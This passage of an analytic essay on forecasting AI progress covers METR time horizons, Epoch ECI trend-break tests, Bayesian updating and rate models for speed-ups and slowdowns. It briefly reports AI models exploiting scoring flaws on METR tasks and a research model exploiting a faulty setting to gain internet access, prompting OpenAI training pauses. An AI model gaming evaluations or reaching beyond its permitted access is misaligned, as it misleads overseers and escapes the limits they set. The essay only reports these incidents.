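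She also gives a reason why the measured horizon might start growing faster. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and many year-long projects may be little more than collections of tasks that take a few weeks. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work could make steady progress on projects of almost any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. To the extent that it does work, someone who interprets the longer horizon as faster AI progress will expect other milestones too soon.

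The AI Futures Project revised its timelines in early 2026 partly because of the same METR trend, which it considers flawed but still the best single piece of evidence on coding automation. It also cites revenue from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on METR's tasks. But Anthropic's total revenue had only kept growing tenfold a year, as before, which supports the earlier pace of AI progress rather than a faster one.

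Cotra didn't revise all her forecasts. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Some forecasters thought that was a bit high, including people who usually expect faster progress than she does. After February she still thought 10% was about right, because automating research also takes judgment and creativity, where AI remained weaker than human researchers. But she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out automation within the year.

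Her January forecasts also show that a forecaster can sometimes find a problem with an estimate of speed before any news arrives. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, her forecast implied three doublings, from 5 hours to 40, but her median forecast for the time horizon was 24 hours. The conversion is too rough to show that either forecast was wrong, but the mismatch gave her a reason to recheck the time horizon forecast.

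### What a run of misses adds

One miss rarely separates noise from a faster trend, but several misses in the same direction can. If a forecaster's medians are well calibrated and the errors are independent, each outcome has an even chance of arriving early. Five early outcomes in a row then have a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. (The chance of five on the same side, whichever side that is, is 1 in 16, which is the fairer figure for someone who would have been just as struck by five late outcomes.)

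AI forecast errors are seldom independent. For n errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the equivalent number of independent errors is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Ten misses with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry the weight of about 1.8 independent misses (10/5.5). The total stays below 2 no matter how many more misses with the same correlation the forecaster adds.

Correlation also makes long runs much more common. If the errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, each one behaves like the difference between its own random draw and one shared by all the errors. Five errors are all positive, meaning every outcome came early, only if the shared draw is the lowest of the six, which has a 1 in 6 chance. For ten early outcomes the chance is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the errors were independent.

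A run of early outcomes is weaker evidence that a forecasting method is biased when the forecast errors are correlated. Say a forecaster starts with a 20% credence that their method has a bias that makes outcomes arrive early 80% of the time. After five early outcomes, that credence rises to 72% if the errors are independent, but only to about 43% if their correlation is 0.5. The forecaster should take possible bias seriously in either case. Five benchmark results from one new model justify the smaller increase at most, while five results spread over several years and several kinds of task come closer to justifying the larger one.

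Counting the outcomes on each side of the median ignores how far from it they fell. Five outcomes in a row at the 55th percentile are a run, but the forecasts were nearly right and need only a small correction. Five independent outcomes at or above the 95th percentile would have a chance of about 1 in 3 million if the forecasts were right, so the forecaster should question the model that produced the range. The filter's formulas assume the amount of noise and the rate of change are known, and if those values are wrong, the gains are wrong too. A correct model's misses show no pattern on average, so a run much longer than the model allows is evidence against the model.

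Forecasters usually repair the model by assuming that the speed of progress changes more than they had thought, which means choosing a gain further down the table and giving each new result more weight. They might instead replace the model with a broad average of how long other technologies took to reach comparable goals, but that wouldn't necessarily shorten the timeline. A model can predict too little progress on next year's benchmarks and still give an earlier date for AGI than that average would.

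Cotra's February miss did not continue a pattern in her earlier forecasts. Planned Obsolescence reports that for 2025 she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3's score. Like most forecasters, she greatly underestimated revenue. If she had corrected her 2026 benchmark forecasts based only on her 2025 benchmark errors, she would mostly have lowered them.

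### Why the same result can move people in opposite directions

How much a forecaster should update also depends on what they believed beforehand. Lifland made this point in a discussion of whether the doubling time of AI's time horizon had fallen from seven months to four, and what that implied for AGI by 2027. Kokotajlo had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, and Lifland thought Kokotajlo should lower that estimate slightly. Lifland's own estimate was 20% to 25%, and he thought it should stay about the same. He thought people at 10% or below should probably raise their estimates.

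That is consistent with Bayes' rule. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises everyone's credence, but a single ratio compares only two possibilities, and here there are at least three. Suppose AGI by 2027 has a 2% chance on a slow trend, 20% on a medium one and 80% on a fast one. A new result is twice as likely on the medium trend as on either of the others. Three hypothetical forecasters then update as follows.

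| Starting credence in slow, medium and fast trends | AGI by 2027, before | AGI by 2027, after |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 35%, 55% | 51% | 43% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 25% | 23% |
| 85%, 14%, 1% | 5% | 7% |

All three become more confident in the medium trend. The person at the top shifts most of that confidence from the fast trend, so AGI by 2027 looks less likely to them, while the person at the bottom shifts most of it from the slow trend. News that progress is "faster than the old trend" is therefore disappointing to anyone who expected even faster progress. When someone says that everyone should shorten their timelines after a new result, a forecaster needs to know which trends the speaker is comparing and how much weight the speaker gave each one beforehand.

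### How people react to signs of a new trend

Companies have made costly mistakes both by overreacting to signs of change and by underreacting to them. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers investing in a manufacturing method based on X-rays and moved substantial resources into it, but the industry never adopted it. The bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, use these cases to introduce three experiments on when people make each mistake.

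Participants saw red and blue balls drawn one at a time. The draws began from a mostly red bin, but before each draw there was a fixed chance that they would switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Massey and Wu varied this chance to make the setting stable or unstable. They also varied how different the two bins were, so that each ball was a clear signal or a noisy one. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the mix of balls in each bin.

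If the first ball is blue, the probability that the bin has changed depends heavily on the chance of a switch and the mix of colors in each bin. With a 2% chance of a switch, and one bin 60% red and the other 60% blue, the probability is only 3%. With a 20% chance of a switch, and a 90% majority color in each bin, it is 69%. The participants responded to the ball itself and made too little allowance for the setting. Massey and Wu call this mistake system neglect, and predicted that it would lead to relatively more overreaction in stable, noisy settings and more underreaction in unstable, clear ones.

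In the first experiment, 40 participants estimated the probability of a switch after every ball. They underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings. In the least stable and clearest setting, the typical revision was 11.6 points when it should have been 23.1. In the most stable and noisiest setting, it was 2.2 when it should have been 5.6. The shortfall in points was larger in the clear setting, as predicted, but people made a slightly larger share of the correct revision there, so this comparison only weakly supports the theory.

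The second experiment was a better test because Massey and Wu matched the sequences of balls across settings, so that the right final answer was nearly the same in each, at about 40%, 50% or 60%. People who allowed properly for the setting would have given nearly the same answers too. Instead, participants gave higher probabilities when the balls strongly suggested a switch in a stable, noisy setting than when the balls were less striking but the setting made a switch likely. For 29 of the 32 participants, most of the comparisons went in the predicted direction.

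In the third experiment, 50 participants only had to predict the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. On average, they started when the probability of a switch was only 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, but waited until it was 90% in the most unstable and clear one. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, whereas participants in the first experiment had mostly adjusted too little. Fan and colleagues' participants showed the same difference between judging and forecasting.

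Massey and Wu connect their results to earlier work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who found that people focus on how striking evidence is and neglect how reliable it is. For example, if a coin lands on one side 70% of the time but you don't know which side, the odds that it favours heads depend only on how many more heads than tails you see. Four heads in five flips is a difference of three, which makes the odds about 13 to 1. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is a difference of four, which makes the odds about 30 to 1, even though it looks less convincing.

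A time horizon that more than doubles in two and a half months is like the four heads in five flips. The trend had been fairly steady since 2019 and the new measurement was very imprecise, and people tend to overreact under those conditions. The 2022 result on MATH was closer to the opposite case. The score was 50% where superforecasters had expected 13%, and measurement error could explain little of that gap. Anyone who thought language models were changing quickly therefore had reason to revise their views substantially, but people in that position tend to revise too little.

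The comparison has limits, because AI forecasters have to estimate both the chance of a change in trend and the reliability of each signal. Massey and Wu acknowledge that most real decisions are like this, and they advise putting more effort into understanding the setting. For an AI forecaster, that means finding out how noisy a benchmark is and how often its trend has changed before interpreting the newest score.

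Practice doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) tested whether people improve with experience in 12 settings of this kind. Participants improved on average, but they learned a good deal in some settings and almost nothing in others. How much they learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was and how unpredictable the setting was. In the first of the 2005 experiments, participants found out at the end of each sequence whether the bin had switched, and when. AI forecasters rarely get feedback that clear, and can still disagree years later about whether a trend changed.

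## Whether the speed-up since 2024 is a trend or noise

In 2024, METR's time horizon and Epoch's ECI both began to rise faster. The time horizon doubled about every seven months overall from 2019 to 2025, but estimates of its doubling time since 2024 range from three to four and a half months. The speed-up could be noise, a one-off jump, or a trend break, meaning a lasting change in the rate of progress.

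Forecasts depend heavily on whether the speed-up is a trend or noise. The longest horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure is 16 hours. Going from there to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. That is 10 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 14 months if it doubles every four months, and two years if it doubles every seven months.

### One line or two

The usual test for a break compares one straight line through the data with two lines that meet at a break date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that each had the highest ECI score at release. It tried 5,000 break dates and chose 8 April 2024, which left the smallest errors. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration.

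A bent line will always fit at least as well as a straight one, because the extra flexibility lets it follow the noise. Statisticians therefore penalize a model for every number it has to estimate. A straight line needs a starting level and a slope, while a bent line also needs a second slope and a break date. In Epoch's data, the bent line improved the fit by 9.2 points. The penalty for the two extra numbers was 4 points under the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and 5.7 under the stricter Bayesian information criterion (BIC), so the bent line scored better on both.

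The result on the stricter scale corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5.7 in favour of a break. A forecaster who had given a break a 50% probability would now give it 85%, and one who had given it 20% would now give it 59%.

Choosing the date after seeing the data also makes a break look more convincing. If Epoch had named April 2024 in advance, a steady trend with random scatter would have produced an improvement in fit this large only about 0.7% of the time. Counting the date as another estimated parameter raises that to about 3%. Both percentages come from standard F-tests on Epoch's published figures, which treat the 17 errors as independent. A more exact correction would be to simulate thousands of series without a break, find the best break date in each, and count how often adding that break improves the fit as much as it does in the real data.

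Epoch checked how much the result depended on particular models by drawing 2,000 random samples from the 17 records. A bent line scored better than a straight one on the stricter scale in about 80% of the samples. A similar exercise put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and the break date between March 2023 and August 2024. So there is fairly good evidence of a change, but much weaker evidence of its date and size.

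A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, applied the same test to time horizons, and the bent line again did better. When the author repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the models, half of the break dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in 20 fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. The spring date puzzled the author because the most obvious cause, OpenAI's release of o1-preview, came in September 2024. That model was the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

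### Testing the trend on later models

A better test is whether a line fitted to earlier models predicts later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, measured how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process.

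The first three had sped up. WeirdML had not, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Overall, the best predictions came from two lines that didn't have to meet, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several curves that bend gradually upwards also predicted well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

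A jump could explain the puzzling spring date. In Epoch AI's data to 1 September 2026, the ECI rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. In September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other one, about nine months of progress at the slower pace. The two lines meet in early February 2024 if extended backwards, so a test that forces them to join will tend to put the bend months before the jump. A jump can't be the full explanation, because in the LessWrong post, several models without this kind of reasoning were also on the faster trend. Commenters suggested that companies were already using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on tasks a computer can check.

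The models that set records in 2026 provide another test. The table extends three lines drawn from earlier models: Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models, a line through every record from GPT-4 to the end of 2025, and a line through the reasoning models that set records by then.

| Model, release date in 2026 | Non-reasoning line | Single line since GPT-4 | Reasoning line | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
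| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 142 | 155 | 156 | 156 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 142 | 156 | 157 | 159 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 143 | 158 | 159 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 144 | 160 | 161 | 162 |

Progress did not return to the earlier pace, and the 2026 scores were slightly above both the single line and the reasoning line. The single line was only about a point worse than the reasoning line, because most of the data used to fit the single line came from the fast period. The 2026 scores are therefore strong evidence that the fast pace lasted, but weak evidence about whether it began with a bend, a jump or both.

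From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the index rose at 15 points a year. No model had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, when the record was 2.7 points below the trend, or about ten weeks behind. The record rises only when a new model beats it, so a gap of that size doesn't establish a slowdown. On that trend, the index would reach 169.9 at the end of 2026, within a point of Cotra's January forecast.

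### METR's doubling times

In January 2026, METR published doubling times on both its old and new sets of tasks.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The speed-up appears in both columns, so the new tasks did not create it, though they did make it look larger. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new set is better, but that its slightly different mix of difficulty slightly changes the trend. It didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the long-run figure for the new tasks relies on old estimates for those years.

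The starting date matters at least as much. On the old tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo had reached only 6.6 minutes by April 2024. A trend line starting in 2024 therefore begins near the end of a flat period, so some of the 89-day pace may have been recovery from that period.

Other estimates are a little slower. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time in early 2026 from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. They cited METR's new tasks, newer models that had kept to the fast trend, and their own further analysis. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that time horizons rose sixfold in the nine months after METR's first paper on the measure, which is a doubling every three and a half months. It was written by a co-author of that first paper, and it also warns that many people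 overstate how precise the measurements are.

### How far the newest horizons could be wrong

METR fits an S-shaped success curve for each model, and this curve gives a very capable model almost no chance of failing a one-minute task. If the model does fail a few of these tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower and can cross the 50% line at a longer task length.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that better performance on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When the analyst recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had solved every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9.

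The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Even if the full cut applied to the newest models in the January table and none of it to the oldest, the doubling time since 2024 would rise only from 89 days to about 93.

Other reasonable choices would mostly lower the newest horizons further.

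| Change to the calculation | Effect on the most capable models' 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| A different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Only tasks METR has kept private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Allowance for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |

The main problem is the shortage of long tasks, which had also made Cotra cautious. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Its estimates for the rest are often wrong by a factor of three or four. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, so a model that solves those tasks gets too much credit.

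A few tasks can therefore change a result substantially. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's 40% drop came from four public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had succeeded on them 0% to 50% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's analyst suspects the drop mostly reflects how few tasks there are.

How METR scores cheating adds more uncertainty. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR looks for such attempts with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then decide whether to change the score. Their decisions matter a lot when a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. This was the case for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. If reviewers rejected one in five of its successes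 on 12-hour tasks, its success rate at that length would fall from 50% to 40%. If the slope of the curve stayed the same, its 50% horizon would then fall to about six hours, a difference of three or four months of progress on the fast trend.

All of this weakens conclusions about a single model more than it weakens the trend. An error that inflates every horizon by the same percentage leaves the doubling time unchanged. The most pessimistic combination of adjustments that METR published puts Opus 4.6 at 5 hours 9 minutes instead of 12 hours. The horizon would then have doubled every 164 days since March 2023, when GPT-4's was 3.5 minutes, instead of every 138 days. That is still faster than the long-run doubling time of 196 days.

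METR has made a similar point in reply to critics. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticized its "egregious" confidence intervals and said it had too few long tasks. METR accepted that Opus 4.6's true horizon was beyond what it could measure accurately, but argued that differences between models are usually significant because much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which all the models share.

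The data are much less informative about where the trend is going. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong post, fitted four growth patterns to the results: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but if growth levels off as in the last pattern, AI almost never reaches a one-month horizon. Thomas Kwa, who works on the measure at METR, suggested that data going back to GPT-2 would favour steady or slightly accelerating growth. The author added the older models and still found little difference in fit.

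### Why a steady trend surprised people

In October 2025, many people in the AI industry were pessimistic. Wiblin recalls that the public had seen GPT-5 as a failure, although it was exactly on trend, and that the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop". Two months later, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The main cause of this change was Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found they could trust with substantial projects.

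Opus 4.5 changed people's minds, but its result on the ECI was not unusual. The model scored 150, three points below the record at the time and four below the trend.

Wiblin's explanation is that models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step of a long task, until delegating the task saved time. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 13% of these projects. If the error rate halves to 1%, it will finish 37%, and if it halves again, 61%. Even if each halving takes the same amount of time, users will notice a sudden change when the model becomes worth using. Companies had also concentrated on coding agents, so coding could improve faster than the average across many benchmarks.

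Like Wiblin, people who had expected the ECI to keep rising by 14 to 16 points a year therefore had reason to shorten their timelines for useful agents, but not to raise their estimate of how fast the index would rise. People who had expected progress to stall had reason to raise that estimate, but only to the rate AI had already sustained for a year.

### The Mythos jump

The clearest candidate for a new break in the trend in 2026 came from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview made six months' progress in three, after two years of steady improvement. Wiblin found this the most shocking graph in the model's release notes because, if the faster pace had continued,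 AGI would have arrived in half the time.

Anthropic tests for acceleration by splitting the series at an earlier model and dividing the slope after the split by the slope before it. Just after a jump like this one, a split three months back gives a ratio of 2, whether the jump is a single step or the start of a faster trend. Results from later models will distinguish the two. If progress returns to the old rate, the ratio falls to 1.6 two months after the jump and 1.2 a year after it, but if the trend has changed, the ratio stays at 2.

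Progress appeared to return to its old rate over the next two months. Wiblin finds this even more significant because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos heavily in their own research, which should have sped up progress if AI was already helping much.

Mythos's size could explain the jump. Anthropic appears to have trained the model from scratch, and it is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the previous Opus generation. Larger models generally perform better, and Anthropic may have built one this large sooner than past trends implied. Wiblin expects companies to train a new largest model every year or two, with a similar jump each time. If each jump added three months of extra progress and came every 18 months, average progress would be about 17% faster than progress between jumps, not twice as fast.

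Epoch's public index supports the idea of a jump at one company. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, released in April and May 2026, were each about four points below the trend for the leading reasoning models. Claude Fable 5, released in June, was half a point above it. Anthropic had moved from behind the trend to roughly on it, but the frontier as a whole had not accelerated.

But only two data points show the return to the old rate, and METR's November finding, which covered unreleased models, is evidence against it. Progress inside a company can speed up before Epoch's scores change.

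### Whether the faster pace will last

The best argument that the speed-up will continue is that it has already lasted through several generations of models. The ECI has stayed close to its new trend line for almost two years, while people repeatedly predicted that AI progress was about to stall. The speed-up also extends beyond METR's tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and programming were doubling every two to six months. Reasoning models are a plausible cause, and companies are still improving them. METR's November result suggests an even faster pace.

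These results support each other less than they seem to. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI and time horizons may come from a shared flaw in measurement, since developers choose benchmarks with current models in mind. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

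The same cause could also make the speed-up temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. Commenters on the essay thought this was already visible in METR's horizons at an 80% success rate, which seemed to have returned to their earlier growth rate after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The 50% and 80% horizons had previously risen together, so a gap between them suggested that something was inflating the 50% figures.

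METR's later analysis partly explains that gap. A curve that is too shallow makes the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short, and other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. The 80% series therefore probably overstates the slowdown, just as the 50% series overstates the speed-up. The true pace is likely between the two, which is a good reason to prefer a doubling time of about four months to METR's 89 days.

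Even a temporary speed-up would leave AI permanently ahead of the old trend. Two years of doubling every three and a half months, instead of every seven, makes AI's time horizon about ten times as long as it would have been. At the old pace, that extra growth would have taken another two years. Even if growth returned to the old pace now, a forecaster who had used the old trend should still move every milestone about two years earlier.

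A slowdown would take months to show up. Epoch publishes a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time if the trend holds. If the ECI had returned to its old rate of 6 points a year right after Fable 5 in June 2026, new records would have stayed inside that range until late December. If the pace had doubled instead, they would have left it in late October. Even then, one model outside the range would be weak evidence, because one in ten should fall outside it by chance.

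## Allowing for speed-ups and slowdowns nobody has named

A forecaster can extend the past trend in AI progress and adjust it for anything specific they expect, such as a chip shortage. Some people argue for a further allowance for causes nobody has named yet, because few forecasters foresaw the causes of recent progress. This allowance is easy to get wrong, because the trend may already account for such causes and because they can also slow progress.

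### The case for an allowance

Much of the progress since 2022 came from reasoning models, agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), and heavy investment. Revenue growth that almost nobody predicted helped attract that investment.

People who reason from known factors tend to miss causes like these, because people can usually name an obstacle before they can name its solution. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 a common view in the industry was that AI couldn't do substantial jobs until it became 100 times more reliable or could keep learning on the job. Claude Opus 4.5 changed that view within two months, although he could see no progress on any of the supposed obstacles beyond steady improvement from the usual methods. A forecaster who had listed every factor known to help or hinder agents would have included the obstacles but found little to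 offset them.

Companies are also searching harder for new advances. The computing power available for AI triples every year, and Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending in 2026 at about $600 billion. Some advances don't need computing power to grow faster. According to *METR Time Horizons*, training compute grew no faster during the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 than before. A forecaster who tied progress to computing power would have missed that speed-up, and has no obvious reason to think reinforcement learning was the last method of its kind.

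### A rate for trend breaks

A forecaster can quantify this by treating trend breaks as random events, like earthquakes, with an unknown average rate. If that rate is λ breaks a year, the number of breaks in t years follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^(−λt).

Since the forecaster doesn't know λ, they need a probability distribution over it. A gamma distribution is convenient because it works like a past record of a breaks in b years. If the forecaster then sees k breaks in n years, they add these to the record:

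expected rate = (a + k) / (b + n)

chance of no break in the next t years = [(b + n) / (b + n + t)]^(a + k).

Suppose the forecaster's starting view is worth one break in five years, and they then see two in four years. The record is now three breaks in nine years, so the expected rate is one every three years. The chance of no break in the next three years is (9/12)³, or 42%, which leaves 58% for at least one. (Someone certain of the one-in-three rate would say 63%. The figure here is lower because the true rate may be low.)

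The result depends heavily on what counts as a break. The next table keeps the same starting view and changes only the number of breaks counted in the four years to the end of 2026.

| What the forecaster counts | Breaks | Expected rate | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because progress followed one gradually steepening curve | 0 | One in 9 years | 25% |
| The 2024 speed-up | 1 | One in 4.5 years | 44% |
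| Also the speed-up at Anthropic that METR reported in November 2026 | 2 | One in 3 years | 58% |
| Also the arrival of useful agents and the Mythos jump | 4 | One in 1.8 years | 76% |

The last row applies the definition loosely, because neither the agents nor Mythos clearly changed the long-term rate of progress. METR also isn't sure of the finding behind the second break in the row above. A cautious forecaster's estimate would therefore be closer to 44% than 58%.

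The starting view matters less than the date the count begins. With two breaks counted, halving the starting view's weight raises the chance from 58% to 61%, and doubling it lowers the chance to 54%. The start date matters more because people tend to begin counting shortly before the first break that caught their attention. If the same two breaks were the only ones since the start of 2019, the first year of METR's trend, the record including the starting view would be three breaks in 13 years, and the chance would be 46%.

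The model also assumes that the rate stays constant, though growing investment could raise it. And the 58% is the chance of a break of any size, so the chance that progress will double in speed is much lower.

### What the trend line already includes

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, or about 4% per improvement. Someone who extrapolated the record halfway through would have been relying on dozens of ideas that nobody had thought of yet, so adding a separate allowance for unknown ideas would have counted them twice.

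The same objection applies to AI as a whole. An AI researcher told Wiblin that a decade ago some work took a machine-learning PhD student a year, and that it would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. That is loosely a 365-fold gain in productivity, yet it only kept progress roughly constant. If new ideas get harder to find, progress will stay steady only if unforeseen advances keep coming.

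Suppose AI makes one unforeseen advance a year on average, and each eventually adds three doublings to the time horizon. Extending that trend of three doublings a year for three years gives nine. The forecaster shouldn't add more for "unknown advances", because they already account for the whole trend. But the number of advances is random. There is about a 20% chance that no more than one will arrive in those three years, which would eventually add at most three doublings, and an 18% chance that five or more will arrive, which would eventually add at least 15. The possibility of unforeseen advances should therefore widen the forecast without making it earlier.

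A forecaster who allows for faster progress needs evidence that advances will come more often than they used to, or matter more. The speed-up in 2024 is some evidence that this can happen. Extending the pace since 2024 already includes the effect of that speed-up, but the forecaster can still use it to estimate how often the pace changes. Raising the forecast again because reasoning models came as a surprise would count the same speed-up twice.

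### Gains that can be made only once

Some speed-ups also use up what makes them possible. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power used to train a model. A company can increase that amount 50-fold without a larger total budget by raising the share to half. After that, the share can at most double, and growth beyond that requires a larger budget. *METR Time Horizons* bases its slowdown forecast on this reasoning.

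Chip supply has a similar limit. Wiblin notes that the stock of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies have grown much faster than that, partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, games and ordinary computers. By 2030 they will be using a huge fraction of the total, and he expects progress to slow then unless something new turns up.

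Spending more on each task could still produce a one-off gain. Redwood Research found that AI completes METR's tasks for around 3% of what a human would cost, so companies could let a model work about 30 times as long on an important problem before it cost as much as a person. Wiblin expects a single jump, perhaps not a large one, after which progress would continue at the old rate.

These limits weaken the case for an allowance but don't remove it. Reinforcement learning was a one-off gain that arrived before progress had stalled, and better scaffolding or a way for models to keep learning could be the next. But progress slows again when a temporary speed-up ends, so a forecaster who treats the start of one as a reason to expect more speed-ups should also expect the slowdowns that follow them.

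### Slowdowns

The rate model works for slowdowns too. With the same starting view and none seen in four years, the chance of at least one slowdown in the next three years is 25%. If the flat year after GPT-4 on METR's tasks counts as a slowdown, the chance rises to 44%.

A few possible causes already have names, including the difficulty of building data centres. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. The three-year total is about a seventh of what the industry is spending in 2026 alone, so opposition hasn't yet stopped the expansion, but it could matter more if power also becomes scarce.

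Trouble with messy work could delay AGI without slowing progress on benchmarks. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also invented a floor plan for an official application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin counts results like this as the only evidence from the first half of 2026 that lengthened his timeline. He also points out that most new cafés fail under human managers, and that nobody has a good way to measure whether AI is catching up on messy work or falling further behind.

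In 2026 safety problems also began to delay the leading companies. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, reported in August that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks because of security risks in its next model, Astra. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a faulty setting to get limited internet access. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* dates that incident to 2 September and the restart to 1 October, so the second pause lasted about four weeks at most. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that OpenAI also cancelled the model's October release after it failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty.

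These delays were short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, at most seven weeks after the cancelled model was due. If the time horizon doubles every four months, seven weeks is about 0.4 doublings. The new model was also better than the last one OpenAI had released. It beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

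The two pauses and the cancelled release therefore don't amount to a trend break. They happened at one company within a few months, for related reasons, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. But they show that a company will stop training when its models behave badly enough, and more capable models could give it reason to stop for longer. Wiblin notes that by July Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all said they wanted the world to be able to coordinate a pause.

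Even an unlikely slowdown deserves attention because it delays a milestone by more than an equally large speed-up brings it forward. If a milestone is three years away at the current speed and the speed doubles after a year, the remaining two years of progress take one, and the milestone arrives in two years. If the speed halves instead, the remaining progress takes four years, and the milestone arrives in five. A forecaster who gives each of these a 25% chance, and no change a 50% chance, still has a median of three years. The mean moves three months later, but the chance of arrival within two years rises from zero to 25%.

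### Shifting or widening

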